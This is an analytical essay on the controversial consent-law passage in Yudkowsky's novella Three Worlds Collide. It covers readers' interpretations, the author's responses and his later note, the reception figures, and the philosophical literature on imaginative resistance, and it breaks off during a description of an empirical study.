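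He had some excuse, since the novella is about aliens and he mentioned that the passage was partly a trial for a different story. But a reason can be short. *Building Weirdtopia* explains its secret science in a few lines. The readers who collected older examples in *Weirdtopias in science fiction* quoted R. A. Lafferty's story about the planet Camiroi, where the law forbids more than thirty-nine people to attend any play, concert or match. Lafferty justifies the law in one sentence, saying that it keeps citizens from becoming mere spectators. Most readers will not want to live there, but because he gives a reason, they can argue with the rule.

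Yudkowsky could reply that the missing reason is part of the effect. If someone told Franklin only that women now vote and sit as judges, he too would feel only shock. But Franklin could ask why, and we could answer from principles he already held, since he had signed a declaration that governments take their just powers from the consent of the governed. Akon has no answer of that kind for the Confessor.

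## What "nonconsensual" could mean in the story's society

The novella explains little about its law, so readers tried to work out what the law might permit, and some hoped to find a version that a good society could adopt. Much of their disagreement arises because "nonconsensual" can describe either sex that nobody asked permission for or sex that somebody refused.

### Defaults and refusals

A reader on LessWrong separated the two meanings with everyday examples. The English upper class once thought it improper to start a conversation with someone without a formal introduction. In America today, people may speak to a stranger in public or tap them on the shoulder, but not grope them. A society's *default of consent* is what it treats as permitted until someone objects, and defaults change. The reader imagined a society in which initiating sex was like asking the time, and people could decline,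 but declining would seem odd.

An *override of refusal* means going ahead after someone has said no. If a woman tells an acquaintance not to tap her shoulder, perhaps because she is an Orthodox Jew, he may no longer do it, even if tapping is normally allowed. The reader thought a tap would then legally be assault. Some overrides are still acceptable, such as when a parent carries a protesting child out of a toy shop.

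The two need different justifications. A default is a guess about what people would say if someone asked them, and it makes sense where asking costs more than guessing wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an approach is unwelcome, *h* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of asking first. Acting without asking is then reasonable when

*p* × *h* < *c*

With conversation, *h* is small and *c* is large, because a society that requires introductions loses many conversations. With sex, *h* is large for us and *c* is small, because asking takes little effort. Another reader similarly wrote that a ban on coming within 96 feet of someone would burden other people far more than a ban on having sex with them.

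Once someone has said no, the act is almost certainly unwelcome, and there is no need to ask because they have already answered. So an argument for a looser default does not support overriding a refusal. The parent in the toy shop relies on responsibility for a child who can't yet look after himself, but Akon is talking about adults.

"Legalized" is a little ambiguous too, because a government could abolish the offence of rape without permitting the act. Fischel (2025) proposes to "decommission" rape law in this way and rely on other criminal laws, civil suits and contract law, because decades of reform have not produced a safer sexual world. But the novella's ancients would hardly have considered a coup over a change in the law alone, and Akon thinks of the act itself as harmless fun, so conduct must have changed as well.

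### Sex as ordinary social contact

One reader proposed that Akon's society has "freedom of intercourse", under which using force to stop someone from having sex with you would be as improper as using force to stop them from talking to you. Walking away might be acceptable but rude, and people would avoid those who imposed themselves too often, as they avoid bores now. The reader argued that unwanted sex is so distressing today because it comes with violence, fear and expectations about personal space, and that it would cause no great sense of violation if people thought of their genitals as part of social space. Someone else added to the comparison with talking that we would miss interesting conversations if everyone needed permission to start one.

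Years later, a commenter found a flaw in the comparison with talking. Sound reaches a listener's ears by itself, so a speaker doesn't have to threaten anyone into hearing. Sex requires access to another person's body, and if that person pulls away, whoever approached them has to give up or use force. The analogy therefore applies to approaching someone without asking, but not to continuing once they resist.

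Readers also had practical doubts. They asked whether "I'm busy" would count as an answer, and what would happen to celebrities or to someone a hundred people wanted at once. One suggested imagining a society where anyone could demand half an hour's work from anyone else, which would exhaust even people who felt no horror at the demands.

The text doesn't fit this reading well either. The Lord Pilot's joke about everyone being suddenly willing implies that unwillingness normally matters. Akon also enjoys the risk in flirting, and he wouldn't if the risk were as trivial as a stranger asking him the time.

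One reader suggested a gentler version, a "tickle fight" among people who cannot imagine deliberately hurting or distrusting one another. This suits Akon's cheerful tone, but the Lady Sensory has often imagined kicking the Lord Pilot very hard, so these people can imagine hurting one another. A tickle fight also stays fun only while everyone trusts the others to stop.

### Reversed roles

Some of the confusion comes from Akon's remark that a woman under the old law could not "take matters into her own hands". One reader took him to mean that the repeal let people retaliate freely against rapists. Another replied that nothing in the story supports this, and took the remark to mean that a man whose flirting went too far was safe under the old law because the woman was not allowed to force him into sex. On this view, women in Akon's world usually make the first move, which would explain why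 he never pictures a man forcing a woman.

Yudkowsky himself was more cautious, telling a commenter that readers need not assume men in general don't initiate sex, only that Akon gets more out of being the recipient, or out of imagining it. He also said he intended "to mildly soften the shock". Readers may therefore learn something about Akon's tastes from the scene but very little about his society.

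Reversed roles explain Akon's ignorance better than they explain the law. A law that lets women force men presumably also lets men force women, and one reader pointed out that it would let men force other men. Another reader doubted the psychology, because rape seems to be worse for the sex that is choosier about partners. If women did the pursuing, men might become the choosier sex and come to dread rape as women do now.

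### Altered minds or bodies

A change of custom might not be enough to make people as relaxed as Akon. One commenter argued that defensiveness about sexual partners varies from person to person but is probably hardwired. For a woman, having no choice of partner could have meant the end of her genetic line, and ties to the wrong partner can ruin a man too. If that is right, more than custom must have changed among Akon's people. Readers suggested biological alteration, in particular heavy editing of the male sexual response. One imagined minds so well trained that they could switch from refusing to consenting in an instant. But people with that power could presumably decide not to use it, which leaves open what would happen to them.

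Akon's people have altered their bodies. The Confessor's face startles Akon partly because it is "untouched by DNA insertion", and the Confessor has taken drugs to raise his intelligence. But they are much warier of changing what they feel. Akon won't risk even caffeine, and in the true ending the crew destroy a star system to keep the Superhappies from editing human feelings. So humans probably haven't already edited their feelings about unwanted sex. If they had, someone would probably have mentioned it while discussing the aliens' offer.

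### Perfect security

Another proposal would make the law almost irrelevant, because everyone could carry a small robot that repels any attack. Rape would be legal, but so would self-defence, and nobody would be in danger unless they had switched their robot off. Some people would do so because they found "risky dating" exciting, and the reader who proposed this thought most people might, once they had lived long enough. This proposal fits Akon's taste for risk better than the comparison with conversation does.

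It also brings back consent, because someone who switches off the robot to enjoy the danger has agreed to the danger, much as a boxer agrees to be hit. The machine now enforces the requirement of consent instead of the law. A commenter objected that a similar idea, in which women had been given a perfect defence, was "trying too hard to make it 'acceptable'", since a future arranged that way would not really be shocking.

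Nobody in the novella appears to have such a robot. When the Lord Pilot gropes the Lady Sensory, no device intervenes, and she has to knee him. The crew might all have switched their protection off, but nothing in the story suggests it.

### What Yudkowsky said he had in mind

In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought of the premise as "the boundaries of consent have been redrawn in different places", not removed. He doubted that anyone could remove them without greatly changing human nature. His future people would still have a place where "no" means "no", and things they shared only with someone they had chosen.

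He gave the example of a forced kiss, which he wrote might be a serious psychic violation in that society but would not carry the threat of injury and death that "rape" implies in ours. He compared it to having a naked photo of yourself posted on the internet. He wrote that these people would have no concept directly matching our "rape", unless it was beating someone up while kissing them, and that beating someone up during sex would sound just as odd to them. He said he hadn't written any of this into the story and that readers were free to interpret it for themselves.

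The photo stands for an act that these people still regard as a violation, so we can't infer from it how they experience the sex they have legalized. But the comparison is serious. One reader had a friend who was still living with the effects of a rape decades earlier that had involved no other assault, and the friend agreed that having such photos published would be similarly traumatic. The people in Yudkowsky's story may be hurt about as easily as we are, but by different acts.

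His contrast between the kiss and rape also depends heavily on violence, but most rapes in the United States today already lack the dangers he removes. Most do not involve the threat or use of further physical harm, and most victims do not believe they are at risk of serious injury or death.

Redrawn boundaries would explain why the Confessor can't find words for the old horror, since his listeners lack the concept. But Akon has the word "cyber-raped" ready when he meets the Superhappies, which fits this explanation less well. Yudkowsky also doesn't say what happens when someone refuses sex. People in his account can refuse a kiss, but if sex now lies outside the boundary, refusing it may have no effect, or custom may require everyone to respect the refusal.

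*Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A* records that Yudkowsky took the detail from an unpublished story in which tradition, rather than law, governs duelling, theft and nonconsensual sex. People there mostly steal by being clever, but "you would never steal a book". Custom in that world can therefore forbid something absolutely even when no law does. It might protect a person's refusal of sex as firmly as it protects books, although he didn't say that it does.

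He described the people in the novella as less afraid than we are, stronger in some senses, less in need of protection, more ethical and "less likely to abuse things". Nonconsensual sex also has different consequences for them. But some might still abuse the law. A town with one burglary every ten years can manage with few police, but it has no reason to make burglary legal, because the victim of that burglary still needs the law.

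### The sexual self

In another version of his comment, Yudkowsky wrote of boundaries "around the sexual self". An asexual woman on LessWrong said this idea finally made sense of something that had puzzled her for years. As she understood it, the sexual self is a special category for people's sense of their own sexuality, and most people consider it an incredibly important part of who they are. That would explain why people think rape is so terrible even when the victim was unconscious and experienced nothing.

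She did not seem to have a sexual self. An invitation to have sex struck her much like an invitation to the cinema. Apart from injury, disease, pregnancy and loss of social status, she had never seen why rape should be more traumatic than being kidnapped and forced to watch a bad film with painfully loud sound. She compared other people's reactions to those of a vegan who finds out someone has hidden an animal product in a meal. The vegan may feel violated even if the product would otherwise have gone to waste and no animal was worse off. Most people who eat meat would be disconcerted to learn they had eaten rat.

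Cultures draw these lines differently, she argued, and a line can lose its purpose. She had heard a theory that the Jewish ban on pork began because pork spread disease, a problem that better cooking can also solve. She wanted to show that people could come to draw the boundary in a very different place, and she offered herself as evidence that a person can lack a particular kind of self. She did not claim that the novella's people lack sexual selves.

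Her account makes it more believable that the harm of unwanted sex depends partly on something that varies between people. But she is one person predicting how she would react to an assault. Her account also supports a change of default much better than a right to override a refusal. She wrote that forcing someone to do something against their will is bad in any case, that she would be more likely than most people to report a rape, and that people who won't respect others' preferences are dangerous. A society of people like her might not bother to ask first, but it would probably still want a law against continuing after a "no".

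### The backpedal ratio

One reader found her explanation plausible but didn't think that was a reason to believe it. He proposed a "backpedal ratio", the length of an explanation divided by the length of the passage it explains. If her ratio was as high as that of writers who argue that the Old Testament has nothing against homosexuals, he thought readers could dismiss her explanation. Given unlimited space, he said, he could always find a scenario in which someone's outlandish remark was benign, so finding one is weak evidence that the author meant it.

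By a rough count, her explanation runs to about a thousand words and the exchange in the novella to about three hundred, a ratio of a little over three. She objected that many of her words were metaphors or reassurances that she herself was not dangerous. He offered to leave those out and thought the ratio still looked bad. Another participant said the comparison with scripture was misplaced, because the fictional world was only loosely sketched and nobody had claimed its law would be good, so there was no moral position to retreat from.

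Yudkowsky sided partly with the sceptic. He wrote that his experience with Orthodox Judaism had taught him to take such a ratio seriously, though he would measure it by "a sense of mental weight" rather than by counting words. She replied that she had not changed his meaning. She took him to be saying that future societies may change in ways that offend us and still function, and she was explaining why that is more plausible than it sounds.

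The sceptic is right that the scenarios are little evidence of Yudkowsky's intentions, since readers could invent a benign version whether or not he had one in mind. His own statement is better evidence, and it is well under two hundred words long. It does worse when judged by mental weight, because readers have to imagine a culture that guards kissing more closely than sex, based on a conversation that never mentions kissing. But the ratio doesn't tell us whether such a society is possible. The argument about moral change would need only one coherent and good version, whoever thought of it.

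### The dilemma

Yudkowsky's lesson needs a law that outrages us but that a good society was right to adopt. If the practice harms no one and overrides no one's refusal, a good society could adopt it, but we would have little reason for outrage once we understood it. If it harms people as rape does now, our outrage is justified, and the society has made a terrible mistake.

If the story relied only on the reader's shock at the word "rape", before revealing that it means something milder in the future, it would mainly show that words change their meaning. It would also leave the ancients' near-revolt unexplained, because they presumably knew what the law allowed.

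A better attempt starts from the Confessor's statement that his generation acted from "a memory of disaster". Suppose the law changed only the default, so that people may begin without asking but must stop at a "no". Those who grew up with it are unafraid and come to little harm. The ancients understand this and still can't bear it, because in their youth an uninvited touch could be the start of something far worse. That society could be good even though well-informed people would be horrified by it.

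Their horror would then be like a war veteran's distress at a firework display, which is real but is no argument against fireworks. The two generations would still agree that nobody may ignore a refusal, so circumstances would have changed more than values. Akon's remark about flirting also counts against this reading, because if he could stop a woman with a word, he would be as safe as the men whose boring lives he pities. The danger he enjoys seems to require that a woman might ignore a man's refusal.

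The remaining possibility is that the law lets people override a refusal, but those overridden no longer mind very much. This comes closest to fitting the lesson, because it involves a real change in values and would still shock us after we understood it. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters could call such a society good, but not someone who thinks that a person's refusal matters in itself, however happy everyone was. Nothing Akon says would give the second person a reason to change their mind.

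## Readers' objections and the author's defence

Many of these interpretations first appeared in the comments under part four, in the days after Yudkowsky posted it on 2 February 2009. The commenters mostly discussed the few hundred words about an old law, although the same instalment also contains the Confessor's bleak account of how people get used to atrocities and leaves Akon with two alien species to deal with.

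Some commenters were angry, but others were enjoying themselves. One thanked Yudkowsky for letting readers identify with the humans "before delivering further culture shocks". Another thought the real problem with such a law was that good-looking people could never cope with the attention, and somebody posted a one-line rape joke.

Yudkowsky told readers that the way the subject had taken over the comments was "not as good as I hoped", but that the reaction wasn't "as bad as I feared" either. He also confessed to "a hidden motive" for including the conversation: he had an entirely different story in mind. A reader later described this as testing the waters. The motive helps explain why the conversation had no preparation or follow-up, which critics complained about most, since the explanation belonged to a work nobody had seen. It is less useful as a defence, because it means that upset readers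 had served as a trial audience without knowing it.

The trial also wasn't a very good test of how strangers would react, because Yudkowsky ran it on people who already knew him, in a place where sex tended to take over the discussion anyway. One commenter warned him not to draw many conclusions from it, because his regular readers were "primed to hear you say weird stuff". The same commenter wasn't surprised that such an emotionally charged taboo had drawn more replies than the hard moral questions, though he thought the dialogue about compassion fatigue was worthwhile and said it had made him notice his own excuses. Another observed that any chance to talk about sex would consume the comments, and that a surprising number of threads on the blog had turned into discussions of pick-up artists.

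### A loaded word without a setting

The fullest protest came from a woman who wrote that the others had "taunted" her into posting. She granted that nobody should expect realism from a story in which a starship has its own 4chan (an anonymous message board). But she wished Yudkowsky had considered that people use rape "to torture and to dominate women" before mentioning it casually in a badly explained line about how mature and well adjusted the people of the future are. She asked whether he meant that in this shining utopia one person could attack another.

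Another reader answered that the society wasn't meant to be perfect or a recommendation, and that he didn't think Yudkowsky was suggesting we would be better off if rape were decriminalized. He took the passage to express the general principle that every century on record has contained things that people a century or two earlier would have considered a moral outrage, and that future centuries will too.

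He was right about Yudkowsky's politics. But "a depiction is not a recommendation" is a weaker defence of this passage than of most fiction, because Yudkowsky called the law a weirdtopia premise, and he defined a weirdtopia as arguably better than our own society. Yudkowsky was asking readers to entertain the idea that a society could be right to have this law, even though he wasn't urging anyone to adopt it in 2009. The woman was objecting to that idea, or at least to how casually he had raised it. The point about past centuries doesn't answer her objection either, because it justifies putting some outrage into the story but not choosing this one.

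The same reader, it seems, commented again after Yudkowsky had explained more of his thinking. She now understood him to have imagined a world in which women are more likely to initiate sex and to ignore a man who tells them to stop. She called this a valid premise for social science fiction, but said that building a story on it was "exactly what you haven't done". She objected that he had used a loaded word without showing the context, and that she had to scroll a long way down the comments to find any. She assumed that in a later instalment a woman would take advantage of a man and everything would become clear, but no such scene followed. She added that women do sexually assault men today, and that a writer shouldn't mention that lightly either.

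Her second complaint is narrower than her first and harder to answer. Yudkowsky could have used Akon's milder phrase, though he had a reason for having the Confessor say "rape". But readers bring the word's full present meaning with them, and the story contains almost nothing to counter it. Readers will happily wait for an author to explain an invented technology, but some readers of part four will have been raped, and waiting for an explanation is harder for them.

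### Women, men and older science fiction

A commenter called Sullivan thought the choice of example was "guaranteed to make a lot of women uncomfortable". Many of them, he wrote, might quite justifiably find it hard to treat the law as a pure hypothetical, whereas the typical white male geek could be shocked by it and still discuss it calmly. He was sure that someone could devise a premise that women could discuss and men could hardly bear to. He had seen a few of these thought experiments on blogs and found it odd that men never seemed to come up with that kind.

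One reply told Sullivan to look up common female fantasies. Yudkowsky didn't accept that argument, writing that people can readily tell fantasies of being raped from real rape as we know it, and that nobody could build a weirdtopia simply by substituting one for the other. His own reply to Sullivan was that making male readers uncomfortable is "as easy as inserting a male-male kiss".

That misses Sullivan's point. A kiss between two men may have embarrassed some male readers in 2009, but it didn't remind them of a danger they planned their evenings around. One commenter made a better suggestion, which was to point out that the law would also allow men to force sex on other men. Male readers would then have to imagine defending themselves, and people might stop picturing what this commenter called a "Gorean hellhole", after John Norman's novels about a planet where men keep women as slaves.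 The change would spread the discomfort more evenly among readers, though it wouldn't make the law any easier to accept.

The woman who had asked about attacks also connected the passage to other science fiction, which she described as full of "weird and anti-female ideas" about ideal sexuality. In her examples, women go naked all the time, sex comes without emotional commitment, or everyone considers it healthy to have as many partners as possible and nobody is jealous. She thought such ideas revealed more about who writes science fiction than about any likely future.

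Yudkowsky had supplied some evidence for this three weeks earlier in *Building Weirdtopia*, where he sketched a sexual utopia that comes close to her list. He could have replied that the consent law was a different case, because he had filled his private weirdtopia with ideas that offended him. But he had also admitted how strongly that world attracted him. Readers cannot tell whether an author included something against his own inclinations or because of them. A woman who had read many ideas included because of their authors' inclinations had some grounds for suspecting that the consent law was another.

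### Damage to the rest of the story

Other readers thought the law undermined the main plot. One, commenting on the novella's introductory page, argued that these humans gave up the protection of personal autonomy when they let person A impose his idea of fun on person B against B's will. The Superhappies propose to do something similar, gently, to the whole species, and he couldn't see what humanity had to complain about, since "there's a legal precedent". Another reader sided almost entirely with the Superhappies and remarked that it wasn't as if humans with legalized rape were moral.

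The commenter who thought the law was supposed to be abhorrent drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought readers should recoil from it for the same reason they should recoil from letting the Superhappies alter human values any further. This is a plausible account of Yudkowsky's intent, but it makes the ending harder to accept. In the version Yudkowsky labelled true, the crew kill fifteen billion people to keep humanity as it is, and a reader who has recoiled from the law will be less sure that preserving such a humanity justifies those deaths.

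The objection about autonomy is especially strong against Akon, because he told the aliens that the Babyeater children were unwilling victims. A defender could answer that people may regard sex as a small matter and the rewriting of their minds as a very large one, much as we let strangers interrupt us but wouldn't let them operate on us. This position is consistent, but it assumes that even unwanted sex is a small matter to these people, which the novella never establishes.

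One critic thought Yudkowsky had the direction of change wrong, arguing that people today are still not clear enough about how bad rape is. Yudkowsky had himself warned against adopting the values of evolution, which rewards whatever spreads genes, so he should have expected a wiser humanity to move further away from rape. On this view, Akon's law is a step backward that its citizens mistake for progress. Another reader, who counted the novella among their favourites, reread it and made a related point: many of the things we do that would have offended earlier generations consist of allowing people more rights. A law that removes the right to refuse does not easily fit that pattern.

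### Alicorn's question

The subject came up again in a LessWrong thread, opened around 11 November 2009, that collected questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. A user called Alicorn asked about the "story purpose and/or creative history" behind the legalization of nonconsensual sex and its apparent general acceptance. Another user had been about to ask the same thing. He thought Yudkowsky obviously wanted an example of future people with abhorrent values, but wondered why he had chosen this one. He suggested that it was perhaps the most horrific-sounding thing for which Yudkowsky could find a reasonable-sounding justification.

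Other users tried to answer for the author. One proposed that these humans were biologically altered and thought of sex much as we think of conversation. Alicorn replied that this would be an answer, though a "skeezy" one, but that she would rather hear it from Yudkowsky. She wrote that it would annoy her if people drew wrong conclusions about her own invented worlds when they could have asked her.

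One reader had studied world-building as her second major at college, and another user invited her to assess the author's. Her first impression was "not good", though she allowed that he might have a sound world in mind and be bad at showing it. She found the gaps in his settings common, distracting and hard to fill, and thought the law legalizing nonconsensual sex was a particularly good example. One user suggested that he left the gaps on purpose, because someone who thinks professionally about the future knows that every detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to come true. Gaps that only a long explanation could fill might give readers a sense of a vast, strange future without tying him to any one version of it. The user conceded that the author would still have to know what belonged in the gaps, or readers would take them for noise.

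Yudkowsky then joined in, writing, "You may be overanalyzing here." He said he had never published fiction he would have considered sending to a science fiction magazine, and that he didn't outline his plots or draw up character sheets. He tried to write stories quickly so they wouldn't take up too much time, and admitted that he had failed even at that with *Three Worlds Collide*. He was talking about how much planning to look for in his fiction, so it would be unfair to quote "overanalyzing" as his verdict on people who were upset about rape.

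His answer doesn't explain this particular gap well, though. In February he had called the premise complicated, so he had evidently thought about it a good deal and left the results out. Another user defended Alicorn, saying that the usual methods of criticism apply to a story however little time its author spent on it, but that it was unreasonable to hold Yudkowsky to a professional's standard.

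Alicorn's general rule was that readers can forgive a bad element in a story if it isn't the point, the point doesn't depend on it, and it isn't bad enough to distract from the point. She thought Yudkowsky's settings met only the first condition. She noted that a plot about three species with incompatible moralities needs its setting, because nobody could plausibly stage it with three boats full of humans on Earth. She called the law "just a particularly easy target" among many bizarre things he had left unexplained.

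Her rule gives a slightly different result for the law on its own. The main plot doesn't depend on the law, because the meeting with the aliens would go the same way without it. But the Confessor's claim that the ancients are too cautious to lead partly depends on it, because readers can't judge that claim without some idea of whether the ancients were wrong about the law. The last condition is hardly in dispute, since Yudkowsky had already admitted that the law took over the comments.

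In the same discussion, one user said that Yudkowsky had kept quiet about the unpublished story because the February reaction had been too negative for him to share it safely. This is hard to reconcile with his own remark that the reaction wasn't as bad as he had feared, unless he had expected a very bad one. Another user thought that silence didn't help his reputation either, because people would quote the passage to attack him anyway and nobody would have a reasonable clarification to link to in reply.

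Yudkowsky addressed the question in his January 2010 video answers, which covered thirty questions from the thread, by describing the unpublished story and its customs. This answered Alicorn's question about how the detail originated, but did less to explain what purpose it served in a different story, whose readers knew nothing about those customs.

### The note under the chapter

Part four now ends with a note signed "Yours, the author", in which Yudkowsky reminds readers that the story is fiction. He writes that in real life it is rape to keep trying to have sex with someone who has said "no" and has not since said "yes", even if the person doesn't resist and has no visible injury. He calls this "the correct place for society to draw the line". He also supports couples who explicitly agree on a safeword, saying this doesn't endanger "innocent bystanders".

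The note has no date, but it was there by 2 November 2019, when a reviewer called Lee quoted it on the Goodreads page for *Three Worlds Collide*. It probably wasn't there when the argument started, because the reader who defended Yudkowsky in that thread wrote only that he didn't think Yudkowsky was suggesting decriminalization. He would have had little reason to be so tentative if a statement from Yudkowsky directly above his comment had already settled the matter.

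Yudkowsky makes one legal mistake in the note when he writes that such conduct is "considered a federal felony" in the United States. Rape is generally a crime under state law, and state prosecutors bring most cases. Federal law applies mainly in places under federal authority, such as federal prisons. States have also differed over whether a refusal is enough or the prosecution must also prove force or a threat. The mistake doesn't affect his stated view that a "no" should be enough.

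The note makes clear that Yudkowsky doesn't want Akon's law in the real world. It doesn't address the complaints about context, women readers or the choice of example, and it seems to have started a new misunderstanding. Lee had come across people who took the mention of safewords to mean that the novella's society had merely legalized consensual rough sex. Lee called the note "infuriating", because sex of that kind is not rape and is already legal. The criticism of those readers is fair, because Yudkowsky presents the safeword as an exception within present-day law, not as a description of what Akon's people do.

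### Later readers

MinibearRex reposted part four for the group rereading in February 2013. The only comment came from a reader called Edmund, and nobody replied to it on that page. He asked Yudkowsky whether the chapter would be better if it dealt with the subject at greater length or didn't mention it at all, whether it had a different emotional effect on men and women, and whether Yudkowsky had since stopped believing anything he then believed about consent. He also wondered whether learning about trigger warnings, which Yudkowsky had mentioned discovering only recently, had changed how he thought about writing on rape. Edmund explained that he would rather talk to a present-day person than to an old text.

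Summaries for people who haven't read the novella tend to fill gaps in the passage and present the additions as part of the plot. TV Tropes, a fan wiki that catalogues storytelling devices, has a page on *Three Worlds Collide* that describes the future humans as thinking that rape "is enjoyable for both parties" and as unable to understand our view even after someone has explained it. Akon never says that rape is enjoyable for both parties. He talks about the fun of taking a risk, which is different from enjoying what happens if the risk goes wrong. The Confessor doesn't explain our view to him, because he thinks no words could.

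RationalWiki mocks Yudkowsky at length, but it treated the novella more carefully than one might expect. A 2021 version of its *Eliezer Yudkowsky* entry lists the novella last among his controversial positions and comments that his actual position is not very clear, although his note had made it clear by then. The entry does mention that Akon doesn't seem to mean what we would mean, and it quotes in full Yudkowsky's remark about his hopes and fears. It also describes the response in the comments as "a massive reaction".

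The numbers don't really support "massive". These are the comments and the net votes that each part has collected on LessWrong over the years:

| Part | Comments | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 139 |
| 2 | 65 | 100 |
| 3 | 55 | 135 |
| **4 (the consent law)** | **97** | **100** |
| 5 | 141 | 92 |
| 6 | 68 | 90 |
| 7 | 92 | 84 |
| 8 | 198 | 117 |

Part four drew an ordinary number of comments, as the other seven parts average about 100 each. It got far more than part three, but part five got even more, helped by a challenge, described on TV Tropes, in which Yudkowsky let readers' proposals decide which ending would count as the true one. There is no sign of a revolt in the votes either, since part four's score is about where the general decline from the first part would put it. At least one reader was unhappy before the law came up, complaining after part three of ten thousand words of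 bad fiction and declaring that the blog had jumped the shark. Part four was unusual in how much of its discussion was about one short exchange.

The controversy is notable mainly for how long it has lasted. New readers with no history on the blog still raise the same complaint. About 1,600 people have rated the novella on Goodreads, and roughly 80% gave it four or five stars while about 5% gave it one or two. But at least four of the thirty reviews that the site displays first object to the passage.

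Lee's objection is the most closely argued. Lee thinks the law does nothing for the plot, and dismisses the idea that the reversal of roles is clever, since men already rape other men. Some readers say that future medicine and therapy would make the consequences small. Lee responds by imagining a bright future that has legalized cutting off other people's arms. If they reply that no reader can relate to wanting to do that, Lee asks whether readers are supposed to relate to wanting to rape someone. Lee then suggests rewriting Akon's speech about flirting so that a child replaces the woman.

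The comparison with arms is a good reply to the argument that only ease of repair matters, since most people would still object to someone taking their arm without permission even if surgeons could regrow it overnight. It works less well against Yudkowsky's own explanation that people had come to draw the boundaries of consent in different places. Lee also takes the novella to treat the law as "somehow" correct. No character quite says this, though Yudkowsky's weirdtopia remark gives that reading some support.

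Two reviewers raised the subject in 2023. One took off a star for "odd statements about rape randomly thrown in the middle". The other had liked Yudkowsky's later Harry Potter fan fiction, but took the passage as proof of his attitude to women and doubted ever being able to read him again. That is a lot to infer from one character's speech, especially when Yudkowsky's own view of consent is printed below it. But this reviewer accepted that the story is more interesting if its humans do something repulsive, and suggested that they could run sweatshops, leave most people homeless, or let the poor die for lack of medical care, all exaggerations of things people do now.

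Any of these would have offended fewer readers and given the story a clearer target, but it would also have changed what the story was about. A reader who hated sweatshops would still hate them afterwards, and Yudkowsky's complaint about ordinary dystopias was that they leave people's moral views unchanged. He wanted a case in which the values themselves had changed, but that didn't require rape. The secret science in *Building Weirdtopia* is also a change in values, and it offended Yudkowsky himself without exposing readers to anything comparable to rape.

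The most recent of the four, posted in September 2026 by a reviewer called Darnell, is mostly admiring. Darnell has had problems with fiction from Yudkowsky's circle before but considers this "actually real science fiction". The "one fly in the ointment" is the discussion of rape. Darnell writes that it might be there to unsettle readers and show them that these humans are not like them, but that it has "the odor of author appeal" (fans use "author appeal" for material that writers include because they enjoy it). The woman who complained in 2009 about the kind of person who writes science fiction had suspected much the same. Darnell spent about as many words regretting that the Babyeaters drop out of the story as on the discussion of rape.

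## Why readers resist stories in which a wrong counts as right

Readers of the novella accepted wormholes, crystalline aliens and a five-hundred-year-old man, but many balked at the law allowing nonconsensual sex. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*, in which readers struggle or refuse to accept that something they consider wrong is right within a story. If readers generally respond this way, any author who tried the same thing would have faced some of the reaction to part four, however well he had prepared readers for it.

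### Hume's complaint and Giselda's baby

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He could enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners, but he objected when a poet described vicious conduct without marking it as blameworthy. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. That sentence gives two reasons for not going along with the poet, that Hume is unable to and that he ought not to, and philosophers still argue over which is the real one.

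Hume also thought that language makes people seem to agree about morals more than they do. The word "virtue" implies praise in every language, so everybody praises virtue, and disagreements appear only when a poet like Homer describes how his heroes behave. The word "rape" implies blame in the same way, so "legalized rape" sounds wrong to readers before they know anything about the law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the modern debate to 1994 articles by Kendall Walton and Richard Moran, who coined the term. In Walton's standard example, a narrator says that Giselda killed her baby and that she did the right thing because it was a girl. Readers accept that the killing happened in the story, but they take the moral judgment as the narrator's opinion. Tamar Gendler observed in 2000 that they want to reply, "That's what you think."

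Another much-used example comes from Brian Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004). Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of a motorway, and a driver named Craig shoots them for holding up the traffic. The last sentence states that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. Weatherson saw several puzzles in that sentence. One is why readers don't imagine that Craig was right. Another is why the author can put a gun in Craig's glovebox just by writing that it is there, but can't make Craig right in the same way. The sentence also jars, and it may make the story worse.

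Imagining something and accepting it as true in a story can each happen without the other. Someone who reads a plot summary of *Oedipus* accepts that Oedipus discovers his lover is his mother, perhaps without imagining it at all. A person watching the play may imagine that he never finds out, while knowing that he does.

### Whether readers can't or won't

Walton thinks that readers can't imagine Giselda being right to kill her newborn. In his view, whether an act is wrong depends on ordinary facts about it, such as whether someone deliberately killed a newborn, and we can't make sense of that dependence working differently. An author can therefore change what Giselda did, but not whether that act was wrong. Weatherson extended the idea beyond morals. If a claim can be true only because of more basic facts, the story has to leave room for basic facts that would make it true. For example,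 an author can't turn an ordinary knife into a television by calling it one, because the knife doesn't do what a television does.

Gendler replied that people can imagine impossible things. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and thought readers could follow it by attending to one part at a time. In her view, readers resist because they are unwilling to imagine that a wrong is right. Readers of realistic fiction apply facts about the world to the story and learn facts about the world from it. They assume that a novel about San Francisco doctors has San Francisco weather, and they may learn something about thyroid disease. With Giselda, they suspect that the author wants them to come away believing that it is right to kill girls, and they refuse.

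The psychologist Jessica Black, in *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports results that partly support each side. Her participants found Gendler's arithmetic story at least as hard to imagine as Giselda being right, which weakens the story as a counterexample to Walton. But in two large studies, people rated themselves less willing than able to imagine immoral worlds, while the gap was small or absent for most other odd claims. That favours Gendler, as far as people can judge what they are able to imagine.

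In another study, Black asked participants to describe a world in which Giselda did the right thing, and worlds in which two strange claims unrelated to morals were true. They wrote more about Giselda, but were more likely to say afterwards that they had failed at that task. So distrust of someone else's narrator isn't the only reason readers resist such stories.

A third group of philosophers doubts that there is a real puzzle. Kathleen Stock argued in 2005 that readers only lack a context, and that Giselda's act makes sense if every girl in her town is forced into slavery. Critics answer that the example mentions no such town and that readers should take it as complete, which would make Stock's version a different story.

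### What changes readers' answers

Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, tested whether context, specifically a story's genre, affects this resistance. Their first study concerned consent. Students at the University of Michigan read an invented Greek myth in which Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity. Her mother appeals to Zeus, who declares the trick just. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the trick was right in the world of the story and how easily they could imagine that it was right.

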